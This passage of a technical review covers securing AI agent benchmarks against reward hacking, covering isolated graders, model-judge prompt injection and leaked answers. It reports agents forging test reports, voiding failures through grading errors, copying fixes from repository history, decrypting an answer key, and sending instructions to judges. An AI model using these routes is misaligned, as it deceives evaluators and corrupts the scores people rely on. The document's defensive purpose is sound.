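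*RecreationWorld* ends the agent's processes and freezes its files before grading. This stops programs the agent left running, but not code that the grader itself starts. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found graders that opened the agent's file in a format that can execute code when loaded. A separate grading sandbox limits what such code can do, but *Avalon-M1* points out that a program could still contain a table of answers.

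The whole design may rest on the assumption that the container software is sound. Houlamy and colleagues accept this assumption so that existing benchmark environments can run unchanged in Docker containers. They rely on developers to patch the escapes that agents find, and they acknowledge that a kernel exploit like the one at OpenAI would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets. Trusting containers saves work and computing resources, but operators who trust them should keep answers and valuable credentials off the host machine.

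### Matching the assumed agent to the one under test

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that an evaluation environment has to be more secure than the agent's intended target. If the target is a well-vetted cryptographic library and the host is an ordinary Linux system, an agent may find it easier to escape its container than to discover a subtle flaw in the library. The skills that help an agent do well on a security test also help it cheat, so a high score gives the evaluator more reason to examine the environment. Abdelnabi and colleagues also think that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on the agent's willingness to do the task as intended, which is a mistake when the test measures adversarial thinking.

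Evaluators have to choose their assumptions before they know how capable the model is, and the previous model's score is a poor guide. OpenAI balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and its agents then found previously unknown flaws in the mirror. It seems safer to plan for the highest capability the evaluation could plausibly measure, and to revisit the threat model for each new model.

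Planning for the strongest possible agent appears to add fairly little expense, although some object that it makes evaluations expensive and unrealistic. Houlamy and colleagues estimate that converting a task to SplitBench cost a median of about $10 at public prices, and agents took about as long on the converted tasks as on the originals. Zeng and colleagues found that honest solve rates changed by at most about two percentage points after hardening. These figures leave out some of the staff time and the cost of maintaining a stricter system.

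The loss of realism is a stronger objection. Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert 202 tasks and failed with 22, 14 of them because of SplitBench's design. The 14 included tasks that needed a running server or special privileges, or had to meet a speed target, all of which occur in ordinary software work. Agents also lost web search by default. An evaluation that drops such tasks may produce trustworthy scores that are less useful for predicting how an agent would perform in a real job.

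Abdelnabi and colleagues face a similar conflict over tests on live systems, which are realistic but hard to control and repeat. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks and adding a live set. An operator could similarly grade most tasks under strict assumptions, run the unsupported ones separately under weaker assumptions, and report two scores. The weaker assumptions may be enough for every task in an internal test of a small model if the results won't affect any important decision.

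### A worked example

A hypothetical company compares coding agents on 200 of its own tasks. Each agent attempts every task five times, for 1,000 runs per agent. In each run, the agent works in a container and installs software from a package mirror that all the runs share. For 160 tasks, the harness applies the agent's changes in a fresh container, runs the tests there and reads the test program's report. The other 40 tasks require work that tests cannot easily check, such as a design document, and a model judge scores them against written criteria. If grading ends in an error, the harness drops the attempt from the results.

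The company must protect the verdicts, expected values, unreleased tests and transcripts, as well as its login for the mirror and its keys for the agent and the judge. An attack could also reach the company's internal network or the public registries that supply the mirror. The agent can influence all of these through the files it submits, the text it writes for the judge, its requests to the mirror and its connection to the model provider. Its code can also exhaust memory or time during grading.

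The company assumes that an agent knows the grading code and the judge's criteria, but not the expected values. It also assumes that submitted code will act during grading and that agents in different runs will cooperate through anything the runs share. The company trusts its container software because it installs security updates promptly and keeps no answers or keys on the machine that runs the agents. It will reconsider that trust if a later agent proves good at escaping containers. It also trusts the separate machine that stores the answers and scores, but not the mirror, because every agent can send requests to the mirror.

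The table ranks the five worst exposures by the number of tasks affected. Where two affect the same number, the one harder to repair comes first.

| Rank | Exposure | Tasks affected | Difficulty of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs can communicate and reach the internet through the mirror | 200 | Hard: replace it with a service that keeps runs apart and gives them no route outside |
| 2 | An agent can remove a failed attempt by causing a grading error | 200 | Easy: count any error the agent could have caused as a failure |
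| 3 | The agent's code can alter the test report | 160 | Hard: redesign the grader so that it compares outputs outside the test container |
| 4 | The agent's text can influence the model judge | 40 | Moderate: separate the text from the instructions and add fixed checks, though some risk remains |
| 5 | Tests accept work that does not complete the task | About 30 | Slow: review and strengthen the tests one task at a time |

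The grading error could change the results considerably. Suppose an agent succeeds in 500 of its 1,000 runs and causes errors in 200 of the others. The harness would leave out those 200 runs and report 500 successes out of 800, or 62.5%, when the true figure is 50%.

The estimate of 30 tasks with weak tests comes from the SplitBench study, where attacks exposed such tests in at least 34 of 180 tasks, or 19%. Applying that rate to the company's 160 tasks gives about 30. But the study found weak tests in 29 of 68 Terminal-Bench tasks and only 5 of 112 DeepSWE tasks, so the company could plausibly have anywhere from 7 to 68 such tasks, and somebody would have to examine the tests to find the actual number.

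Counting the tasks each threat affects is a sensible way to rank threats to the score. Wang and colleagues found that most flaws affected either a single task or a whole benchmark, so a few shared faults can matter more than a long list of local ones. Zhong and colleagues found that when tasks share a harness, one repair can protect many of them. But the count doesn't measure harm to outsiders. The mirror should rank first even if only ten tasks used it, because it is the company's main route to a breach.

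The order of fixes should also differ from the ranking. The company should fix the rule for grading errors at once, because the change is small, and take the mirror offline until it has a replacement. It should redesign the path of the test report before it strengthens individual tests, because a better test helps little if the agent's code can still rewrite the result. Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks they tried to patch remained open to new attacks when the agent and the grader shared an environment, and concluded that such designs need rebuilding.

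## Separating the grader from the agent's work

Grading usually requires running the agent's code, but operators can decide what else is in the environment when it runs. The weakest designs include the tests, the expected answers and the file that holds the verdict, while the strongest include little more than the inputs for the current test.

### Four places for the grader

The table lists four arrangements from weakest to strongest. The last column is based mostly on Houlamy and colleagues' November 2026 comparison of frameworks.

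| Arrangement | What it stops | What it leaves open | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader in the agent's own environment | Reading the tests in advance, if the harness adds them after the agent stops | Altered tools, leftover processes, false test reports | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Lancer (a benchmark of freelance software jobs), typical Inspect tasks that run code |
| Separate user account in the same container | Reading or changing files that permissions protect | Wrong permissions, kernel flaws, anything both accounts use | METR's Task Standard; an option in Harbor |
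| Fresh container that trusts the test report | Interference from anything outside the submitted files | False reports by the submitted code, and answers stored beside it | SWE-bench; DeepSWE |
| Split verification, with answers and verdict outside the test environment | False reports, and reading the answers during the tests | Weak tests, and right values obtained by the wrong means | SplitBench; MirrorCode, for one kind of task |

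Grading in the agent's environment is convenient because everything the agent left there, including a running server, is still in place. When the agent and the tests share a container, Harbor copies the tests in only when grading begins, so the agent cannot read them there while it works. But the tests then run alongside the tools, packages and processes the agent left behind.

Inspect runs its scoring code in its own process on the host, outside the sandbox, which is safe enough for checking a written answer. But when a scorer has to run the agent's code, it typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked. A trusted program then issues the verdict, but it relies on measurements the agent could have influenced. Inspect lets each benchmark choose where to run the agent's code, so a reviewer has to check the individual scorer.

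Running the agent and the grader under separate user accounts is an easy improvement. METR's Task Standard, a format for agent tasks, runs the scoring code in the agent's container but under a different account. Harbor tasks can also specify separate accounts for the agent and the grader. File permissions then keep the agent out of the grader's files, if they are set correctly. An agent with administrator rights can bypass them, and agents often have those rights in tasks that involve installing system software.

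A fresh container removes everything the agent left outside its submission, but it does not protect the result if the submission can write it. The SWE-bench harness applies the agent's patch in a fresh container and reads the verdict from the log that the tests print. Its developers note in the code that a patch can print lines that look like passes, and the harness catches these only if the test command also exits with an error. DeepSWE's grader has a similar weakness because it applies the patch before running the tests, so any file the patch adds is present when they run.

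Protecting the score does not protect the held-out test data. Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks against a harness that computed the score with a clean outside copy of the scoring code. The attacks on the scoring code all failed, but in all 240 runs the attacker could still train its model on the test data. Only a harness that also blocked access to that data stopped both kinds of attack.

### Harbor's move towards separate grading

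Harbor (2026) introduced separate grading sandboxes on 15 May as an option that task authors could turn on. In September, Harbor's documentation still described the shared container as the default, but by 3 December its *Environment variables* labelled the separate grader as the default. Operators would do well to set the mode explicitly for every task, whatever the current default. This also records which mode produced a score.

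In the separate mode, Harbor copies the directory meant for the agent's finished work, plus any files the task declares, to the same paths in the grader's environment. It doesn't copy the agent's logs unless the task is configured to include them, and the tests come from an image that the operator builds for the grader. Harbor can't copy running processes, so the task has to save everything the grader needs in files.

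In October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders, Harbor's developers proposed the Rewardkit Worker. Rewardkit is Harbor's package for writing graders. With the Worker, a grader runs the submitted code under an unprivileged account inside the grading container and checks the output, instead of letting the code report its own result. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the Worker.

The Worker comes close to split verification, but Houlamy and colleagues note that the expected answers stay in the same container as the submitted code. Only file permissions protect them, so the design depends on the kernel and the task's image. Each task's author also decides whether to use the Worker and what to trust. According to the Worker's design document, a grader still fails open if it relies on the submitted program's exit code. All of a task's test cases also share one container. Houlamy and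 colleagues built a competing design, so they are not neutral, but an operator can check these architectural differences.

### What a separate grader removes

Zheng and colleagues examined 419 episodes of reward hacking in 178 task packages from three benchmarks. They estimated whether each of six common isolation measures, on its own, would have made the agent's method impossible. They also tested the measures in a formal model that covers an evaluation from setup to the release of results.

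Each percentage below is based only on the task packages exposed to a given problem. It is the share of those packages in which the measure closes every route that agents used there to cause the problem.

| Measure, used alone | Effect on the recorded exploit routes |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | Removes 82–95% of exposure to each of four problems: seeing protected information, controlling the grader's resources, passing undeclared material to the grader, and taking the score from an untrusted source |
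| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Removes most of what a separate environment removes for protected information |
| Unprivileged account for the agent | Removes roughly half of the exposure to seeing protected information and to controlling the grader's resources |
| Read-only task files | Removes about a third of the exposure to control of the grader's resources |
| Restrictions on kernel calls and privileges | Removes about 2% |
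| Blocked network access | Removes about 2% |

Running the grader in a separate environment is by far the most effective defense, and Zheng and colleagues found that it needs no model calls. An operator who cannot yet move the grader can still hide its files from the agent until grading. Most leaks of protected information in the collection came from files left in the agent's environment.

The low figures for network and kernel restrictions should be read with caution, because nearly all the recorded exploits were local. The study also counted routes to a false score and did not measure breaches, where network restrictions matter most.

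No measure improved failure handling or semantic adequacy. Some other routes remained open because the task created them. An agent may legitimately need to query a mailbox or database that also contains protected information, or it may put something harmful in the one file it is supposed to submit.

Zheng and colleagues checked whether old exploits would still work, so their results can be consistent with those of Zeng and colleagues, who let an attacker look for new ones. In the latter study, the strongest attacker could read the grader's code and still succeeded in 63% of attempts, even after the researchers had moved the grader to its own sandbox and repaired it repeatedly. An agent that finds one route closed can try another, so the range of 82–95% is a poor estimate of how much future cheating a separate grader would prevent.

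Houlamy and colleagues suggest that one reason so many attacks still worked after the move to a separate sandbox is that this sandbox both ran the agent's code and computed the verdict.

### The slice task, step by step

SplitBench keeps expected values and the code that checks them out of the environment where the agent's work runs. In the ABS task, the original test is a single file that runs beside the agent's interpreter. It contains the expression "abcdef"[::2], the expected value "ace" and the code that compares the expression's result with that value. SplitBench sends only the expression to the test environment. The expected value and the comparison stay with a trusted grader, which runs in its own process on the host. Houlamy and colleagues call this grader the Oracle.

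1. Capture: when the agent stops, SplitBench compares the files in the interpreter's repository with the originals. It lists each changed file with a digest, a short fingerprint of the contents. The list leaves out test files and compiled files, so any changes the agent made to those stay behind.
2. Replay: SplitBench copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the task's original environment. It builds the modified interpreter once, before releasing any test inputs.
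3. Challenge: the trusted grader releases a list of expressions to evaluate, including "abcdef"[::2], without their expected values.
4. Observation: a small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and returns whatever comes out, such as the string "ace" or an error message. The adapter contains no answers and makes no judgement.
5. Validation: SplitBench checks that the returned data has the right form and size.
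6. Verdict: the trusted grader compares each returned value with the expected one. For a slice with a step of zero, the right result is an error message.

The full conversion covers 12 original tests with 109 inputs. Its adapter takes about 300 lines of code and its grader about 260.

The design assumes that the agent's code may take over the whole test environment, replace the adapter and invent an observation. A false claim that every test passed has no effect, because the grader checks only the returned values. To pass, the code must return the right value for each input. In a well-tested task, the practical way to do that is to implement the feature, unless the answers are already public. The code receives the inputs but cannot send them to anyone, because the test environment has no network access and SplitBench destroys it afterwards.

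If the original test uses random inputs, the trusted grader generates them from a secret seed, so an agent that has read all the grading code cannot predict them. Some tasks need no test environment. For the chess task in Terminal-Bench, SplitBench reads the agent's answer file up to a size limit, and the trusted grader compares the moves without running anything.

#### A fresh environment for each case

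Tests can also interfere with each other. One Terminal-Bench task requires a program that works in both Python and C, and the original tests run the two versions one after the other in the same environment. Houlamy and colleagues found that the Python version could tamper with the compiled C version before it ran, so a program whose C version did nothing could pass.

SplitBench gives each *case* its own copy of the built environment and destroys the copy when the case ends. A case is one test, or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. The ABS task has four cases. Tests within a group still share an environment, so they are not protected from each other. In the Python and C task, the two versions now run in separate environments, so the attack fails.

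#### Limits on the returned data

Only the observation and any output files the task declares cross from the test environment to the trusted side, so they are the obvious targets for an attack. The observation must be a single block of structured data below a size limit, containing only the fields the task declares, each within a set bound. It cannot include a label for the case it belongs to. SplitBench started the environment itself, so it adds that label without relying on the agent's code.

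At first, these limits did not cover every grader. In one early conversion, the trusted grader allocated memory based on a number in the submission, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. A reviewing agent found the flaw, and the researchers put every grader under a memory limit.

#### Errors as failures

In SplitBench, exhausted memory and malformed data fail the test, just as a crash or timeout does. The agent's code can cause almost any error inside an environment it controls, so none of these errors can void an attempt.

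This rule can penalize honest work, since a correct program that hangs gets no credit. Operators can make this less likely by setting generous time and memory limits and checking that a known correct solution runs within them.

### Results from two benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 and succeeded with 180. One AI agent wrote each conversion and another looked for ways to break it. The reviewer found problems to correct in 173 of the 180, including at least one security problem in 67. Agents can evidently do this work, but their first drafts are unsafe often enough that each one should be reviewed before use.

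Each conversion then had to pass an entry test with four kinds of submission:

- The benchmark's own solution had to pass under both SplitBench and the original, or *native*, grader.
- A submission that changed nothing had to fail under both.
- Plausible but wrong solutions had to get the same verdict from both.
- Attacks written for the task had to fail under SplitBench.

The native graders accepted 230 of these 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a conversion could enter the study only once it rejected its attacks. The native graders' result is more informative, since more than half of the attacks worked on graders that researchers were using to compare frontier models.

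#### Agreement with the original graders

To check whether the secure grader changed what the benchmark measures, the researchers had two agents, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, attempt every converted task twice under each system. They then graded a copy of each attempt's files with the other system. The two systems' verdicts agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons.

The graders disagreed in only 18 comparisons. In five, the native grader counted crashed tests as passed. In twelve, the agent changed the test files to suit its own code or added tests that did not compile. The native grader ran whatever test files the agent left, while SplitBench used the originals. In the last, the submission passed or failed depending on the timing of its concurrent parts.

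The 98.7% excludes five tasks whose native tests check something that a copy of the files does not include, such as a running server. It also excludes seven GPT attempts that SplitBench did not grade because they contained symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Houlamy and colleagues count this failure to grade as an error in two of their conversions.

Pass counts were also similar. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in its two native runs, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT passed 142 in both native runs, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. The 134 could be due to chance or to SplitBench's tighter environment, which removes web search and software installed outside the task's files.

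#### Attempts to cheat

In the main security test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each converted task without solving it. It tried each task twice, once with a description of SplitBench's design and once with the task's adapter and grading code as well. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. Of the 307 that finished, SplitBench rejected 243 and passed 64.

| Cause of the pass | Design description only (139 finished) | Grading code as well (168 finished) |
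|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 42 |

Weak tests explain 47 of the 64 passes. The researchers also ran those 47 submissions through the native graders, and 40 passed. SplitBench was designed to keep the original tests, so it kept their faults too.

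Automated review can miss conversion errors. The reviewing agent approved both of the faulty conversions. In one, a comment in the grading code contained the answer to the chess task, and the attacker read it. The other did not check the package server that the agent was supposed to set up. Houlamy and colleagues advise having a person read each conversion unless the operator runs an attack campaign like theirs.

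The three faked implementations show a limit of comparing values. The adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, so the code shares a process with the adapter and can supply the expected answers without implementing the requested feature. One task was to implement rolling-window statistics in narwhals, a data library. The agent's code passed the work to pandas, a library that already computes them. The trusted grader received the right values and could not check how they were produced. Reviewers could catch such cases by reading the stored submission.

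No attempt passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself, but the attacker worked under restrictions. Its instructions ruled out escaping the container, attacking the network components, sending data to outside services and gaining extra privileges. The researchers added these restrictions because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped the attacker. They reviewed the code for the container and network settings separately, so the evidence for those parts is weaker than for the grading. The attacker also made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. A group of agents that shared discoveries, as in ExploitGym, might do better.

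In a smaller test in the other direction, the same attacker targeted the native graders, but safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. The attacker passed in 71 of the 96 attempts that finished, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 submissions. Too many attempts are missing for a precise comparison, but the results fit the pattern in the larger study.

### Work that resists the split

Most DeepSWE tasks have regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that existing features still work. Rewriting each test by hand would be a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks still rely on the test program's report for these results. An agent could break an existing feature and forge the report, but it could not pass without returning the right values for the new feature.

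Speed targets cause a similar problem. The agent's code controls the environment in which it runs, so it could falsify any time measured there. Houlamy and colleagues excluded four tasks for this reason, along with the three that need a running process.

Harbor partly protects task results stored in a database or web service. The task can run the service in a companion container, which the agent can reach over the network but whose files it cannot write directly. In separate grading mode, Harbor stops the agent's container before saving the service's data and passing it to the grader, so processes the agent left running cannot change the data during collection.

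Harbor warns that the evidence is trustworthy only if the agent never ran code in the companion container. This cannot be taken for granted, since ExploitGym's agents took over a package mirror that they were supposed to use only over the network. In a multi-step task, the protection also applies only to the last step, because the agent's container keeps running between the earlier ones. It does not help if the agent's own server is what is being graded. Harbor advises treating anything collected from the agent's container with the same suspicion as the rest of the agent's work.

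Houlamy and colleagues estimate that their 180 conversions cost about $3,000 at public prices, or roughly $17 each on average. At that rate, the hypothetical company with 160 tested coding tasks might pay about $2,700 to convert them all. Houlamy and colleagues failed to convert 21 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks but only 1 of 113 DeepSWE tasks. At those failure rates, the company would be unable to convert between 1 and 38 of its tasks, depending on how many need services, special privileges or speed tests. It could grade these in a fresh container and report their scores separately.

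### Model judges

The company's other 40 tasks ask for work such as design documents, which have no expected value to compare against, so a model judge scores them. The judge has to read text the agent wrote, which can include instructions aimed at the judge (*prompt injection*) or describe poor work convincingly. Moving the judge to another machine protects its files but prevents neither problem, because the judge still has to read the agent's text.

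Some of ExploitGym's agents tampered with their transcripts to influence a judge that did not exist, so it is unknown whether the tampering would have worked. It might have, since the AI agents that read transcripts for the outside investigation often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. An operator cannot estimate from either observation how often a given judge would award a false pass. SplitBench's results cannot be used to estimate this rate either, because its trusted grader is ordinary code.

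An operator can defend the judge like any other grader that handles untrusted input, by structuring what it reads, restricting what it can return, and using code for everything that code can check.

In BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues divide the interpretation of evidence among six auditor models. Each auditor sees only the evidence for its own question, not the other auditors' verdicts, and returns a label in a fixed format. A label can flag a run but cannot change the recorded events. A misleading passage in one file can therefore influence fewer judgements, and a person can still check the original evidence.

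Harbor's example of a model judge restricts the judge's output more simply. The judge rates how funny a text is, and a script defines a field for the score and writes the number to a results file. Harbor accepts only numbers as rewards, so the judge cannot add a comment that a later program might misread. This protects the programs that handle the score but does little to protect the score itself, because a judge manipulated into giving full marks still returns a valid number.

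The company could limit that damage by asking the judge narrower questions, such as whether a design document explains how the system recovers from a lost database, instead of asking for an overall mark. Code would then add up the answers, so a passage that misleads the judge on one point would affect only part of the score. The company could also require the judge to quote the passage that supports each answer, and have code confirm that the quotation appears in the document. This check would reject answers based on invented quotations, but it wouldn't assess the quality of the quoted passages.

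Harbor's *Reward Kit* lets a grader combine criteria written as code with criteria for a model judge, which can be an agent with its own tools. An agent judge can inspect more of the work, but it can also do more harm if the submission misleads it, so it should have its own sandbox, with no access to stored scores or the answers for other tasks.

The judge also needs an API key for the model provider. If the grader shares the agent's sandbox, Harbor adds the key to that sandbox during grading, when processes left by the agent may still be running there. With a separate grader, a key supplied only for the grading phase never enters the agent's sandbox.

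Even with these measures, a model judge remains easier to influence than a program that compares values. The company should report the 40 judged tasks separately from the 160 tested ones and have a person read a sample of the documents that received high marks.

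## Keeping answers and hidden tests out of reach

A trusted grader protects the verdict only if the agent cannot learn the answers elsewhere. In the attacks on SplitBench, 12 of the 64 false passes relied entirely on answers that were already public. CAISI calls this *solution contamination*, which means that the agent solves a task with information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the real situation the task imitates.

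### Where answers have leaked

Some answers leak from the task's files. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. A running grader can also expose answers. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR in which a model searched the program's active function calls and retrieved the answer the scorer had already calculated.

Repository history is a common source of leaked answers, because many coding benchmarks take their tasks from bugs that developers have since fixed. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to remove the later commits, but it missed some, and IQuest-Coder-V1 copied fixes from those. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a blog review, the model's developers had used outdated container images that still had this flaw. When they repeated the test in the official environment, the score fell from 81.4% to 76.2%. Their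 *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) also gives the lower figure. The AI developer Poolside reports encountering the same leak in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark built in a similar way, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*.

Benchmark authors sometimes publish the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues found that NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, kept all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications in its public repository. In Terminal-Bench 3's record-matching task, an agent downloaded the labels from the public repository the task came from. Zheng and colleagues report that the agent's submission passed all ten tests, even though the grader ran in a separate environment.

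Other people's web pages can also give answers away. Cybench takes its challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors often post write-ups afterwards. CAISI found that three attempts by GPT-5 and one by o3 succeeded because the model found a flag or walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the library it had to fix. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install software, but a package server can also provide later releases that contain the fix.

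Encrypting a benchmark's answers does not protect them from an agent that can also obtain the means to decrypt them. This happened with BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take long web searches to answer. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the model recognised it was taking a test, identified the test and decrypted the answer key.

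Anthropic published its own account of the case and corrected the scores in the model's system card. An improved detection method had flagged three more unintended solutions among the best single-agent results. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent results, it blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 flagged questions. The model still got eight of them right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

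A leak may inflate a score by less than the number of copied answers suggests. IQuest-Coder's original score on SWE-bench Verified meant it solved 407 of the 500 tasks. If it copied a quarter of those answers, or about 100, it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without copying, because its corrected score is only 26 tasks lower. However, the estimate of a quarter is rough, and scores vary between runs. Repeating the affected tasks without the leak gives a better estimate of ability than marking them all wrong.

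An agent can also work out a secret that nobody has leaked, as ExploitGym's agents did by calculating flags from public information. Fixed secrets also become predictable once they enter a model's training data.

Training data is the hardest source of answers to document, because a model that recalls an answer makes no web request and opens no file. Developers often train models on the same public repositories that benchmarks draw on. Houlamy and colleagues attribute the 12 passes mentioned above to answers the attacker either recalled from training or found online, but they don't count the two separately. A benchmark newer than the model protects against recall but not against search, since CAISI points out that an agent can still look up a solution.

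### Remedies and their costs

The remedies below run from weakest to strongest. Each covers leaks that the ones above it miss, so a benchmark may need several.

| Remedy | Leak it adds protection against | Cost in reproducibility | Cost in outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove answers from the agent's environment | Task files and repository history | Small: others need the same cleaned images | Almost none |
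| Hold answers outside every sandbox | Submitted code that looks for answers during the tests | Small: anyone with the answers can repeat the grading | Small: reviewers need separate access to the answers |
| Generate answers for each run from a secret seed | Answers known from earlier runs or published examples | Moderate: an exact repeat needs the seed, and two seeds may produce tests of unequal difficulty | Small, if the operator releases the seed afterwards |
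| Keep a private test set | Public repositories, web pages and most training data | Large: only the holder can repeat the test | Large: outsiders cannot look for weak tests or wrong answers |
| Retire the task | Answers that are already out | Large: new scores no longer compare with old ones | None: the operator can publish everything |

#### Removing answers

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a thorough removal in which the research group deletes all repository history later than the original bug report and allows no network access. The software company Superconductor added a similar clean-up after catching agents searching GitHub for the reference solution. It keeps the history up to the task's starting point and deletes all other branches, links to outside copies and leftover traces of later work. Agents can still compare versions, save changes and read the earlier history, so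 the task remains realistic.

Cleaning the repository does little if the agent can download the history again. During the training of the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next, agents tried to reconnect cleaned repositories to GitHub. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that most of the reward hacking it studied used the public web and repository history. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the accepted fix on GitHub, and in another, Cursor's model Composer 2.5 copied a fix from the history supplied with the task.

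Network rules can close that route. islo-labs' *reward-hack-bench* consists of eight SWE-bench and Cybench tasks whose prompts include a way to retrieve the published solution. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in every trial with an open network and in none under a suitable network policy. The policy did not reduce honest solutions. Because the prompts supplied the idea of cheating, these trials test the network policy but do not estimate how often agents cheat unprompted.

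#### Holding answers outside the sandbox

An operator first has to decide which files count as answers. SplitBench sorts each task's files into public materials that the agent can read, programs that appear only in the test environment, and hidden data that is kept out of both the agent's environment and the test environment.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding held-out tests that check different values from the tests the agent can see. A submission that hard-codes the visible values would then fail.

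#### Generating answers for each run

In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report removing the fixed secrets from their benchmark of web security flaws in case new models had trained on them. When a run starts, containers now generate the secrets from a seed the operator can set. The seed needs as much protection as the answers, because an agent that knows how the secrets are generated could calculate all of them if the operator leaves the seed at a published default.

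Verdicts can still be checked later if the seed is kept secret during a run. SplitBench stores the evidence from every case, so anyone with the run's seed and the hidden data can recompute a verdict. An operator comparing two agents could use the same seed for both and release it only after both have finished.

Seeds help only where a program can generate new questions and compute the right answers. A program can easily generate new strings for the ABS slicing task, but there is no obvious way to generate new variants of a historical bug with hand-written tests. If the grader computes the right answers by running a reference solution, that solution needs to be hidden too.

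#### Keeping a private set

A private test set hides the questions as well as the answers, which protects against agents searching for the answers or recalling them from training. This protection weakens with use because each time an agent attempts a task, the harness sends the instructions and much of the agent's work to the model provider. The evaluator then has to trust the provider not to train on them.

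Keeping tasks private does not fix a weak grader. CAISI reported its highest rate of successful cheating on its internal version of CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks. Agents needed no leaked answers because they could pass by crashing the target server, without using the vulnerability the task specified. Fewer people can notice such a fault when a benchmark is private.

CAISI suggests that evaluators compromise by publishing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and withholding the rest. Outsiders can then check how the evaluator ran and graded the test, but they still have to trust that the hidden tasks resemble the sample. CAISI also suggests sharing solution write-ups, which help reviewers recognise cheating, only on request.

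#### Retiring a task

Nobody can make a published answer secret again, so evaluators must eventually retire a leaked task if its score depends on that answer. Other faults can also justify retirement. R&D World reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined.

When an operator replaces old tasks with new ones, scores from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. This matters most to people who track progress over several years. The operator can reduce the problem by running a few models on both the old and the new tasks. After retiring a task, the operator can also publish its answers, grading code and transcripts so that outsiders can check the earlier scores.

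### The arithmetic of guessing

An agent that cannot find an answer may still guess it. If a task has ten independent yes-or-no checks and the agent guesses each at random, its chance of getting all ten right is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

A single try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. Over 500 tries with fresh answers each time, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^500, or about 39%. In general, with *k* checks and *n* tries, it is 1 − (1 − 1/2^*k*)^*n*.

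Fixed answers make guessing easier because an agent that remembers its failed guesses can avoid repeating them. Trying 500 different combinations out of 1,024 raises its chance of finding the right one to about 49%. Separate runs can also avoid repeats if they share what they have tried.

Feedback helps the agent much more than extra tries do. The table assumes ten yes-or-no checks whose answers stay fixed.

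| What the agent learns from a failed try | Tries that guarantee a pass |
|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 1,024 |
| How many checks it got right | 11 |
| Which checks it got right | 2 |

In the middle case, the agent can change one answer at a time and see whether the total goes up or down. A limit of 20 tries would be a strong defense in the top row and useless in the other two. SplitBench gives the agent no feedback and reports results only to the operator. Zheng and colleagues list probing through feedback as a separate class of attack, alongside leaks through logs. If a task must give feedback, the operator can base it on practice cases and keep separate cases for the final score.

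Adding checks is often easier than policing retries. With 16 independent yes-or-no checks, 500 tries with fresh answers have less than a 1% chance of producing a pass. The checks have to be independent, because a single guess can pass ten questions that all follow from one fact. Long random answers are even harder to guess. CAISI found that all the models it examined had tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, some of them in most attempts, and that none had ever guessed correctly.

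A retry limit should count guesses rather than submissions. One agent passed Terminal-Bench's token-counting task in a single submission, using a file that listed every number below ten million. The limit should also cover all runs whose agents might cooperate.

The way an operator reports results determines how much lucky passes matter. If every task at the hypothetical company had ten yes-or-no checks, guessing would produce about one pass in each agent's 1,000 runs, adding only 0.1 percentage points to its average pass rate. But if the company allowed 500 attempts per task and counted a task as solved when any attempt passed, guessing alone would solve about 77 of its 200 tasks.

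### Whether to publish the grading code

Evaluators disagree about how much of a grader to keep secret. Public code lets outsiders find faults before those faults distort important decisions. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks by reading their code and trying to exploit it. Publishing run logs also helps. CAISI notes that the logs SWE-bench publishes for leaderboard submissions let outsiders later assess how much the repository-history leak had affected the rankings.

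But agents can also read public code, as ExploitGym's agents did. R&D World reports that in METR's 2025 tests, models hacked the reward in every run of certain research tasks where they could see the scoring function. Those were selected tasks and older models, but the far larger study by Zeng and colleagues found the same advantage from seeing the scoring function, even when the grader ran in its own sandbox.

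Houlamy and colleagues reply that a well-designed grader needs only two secrets, the hidden data and the seed for each run. Everything else can be public, including the grading logic and the framework. Cryptographers apply a similar rule to ciphers, which should remain secure even when an opponent knows everything except the key.

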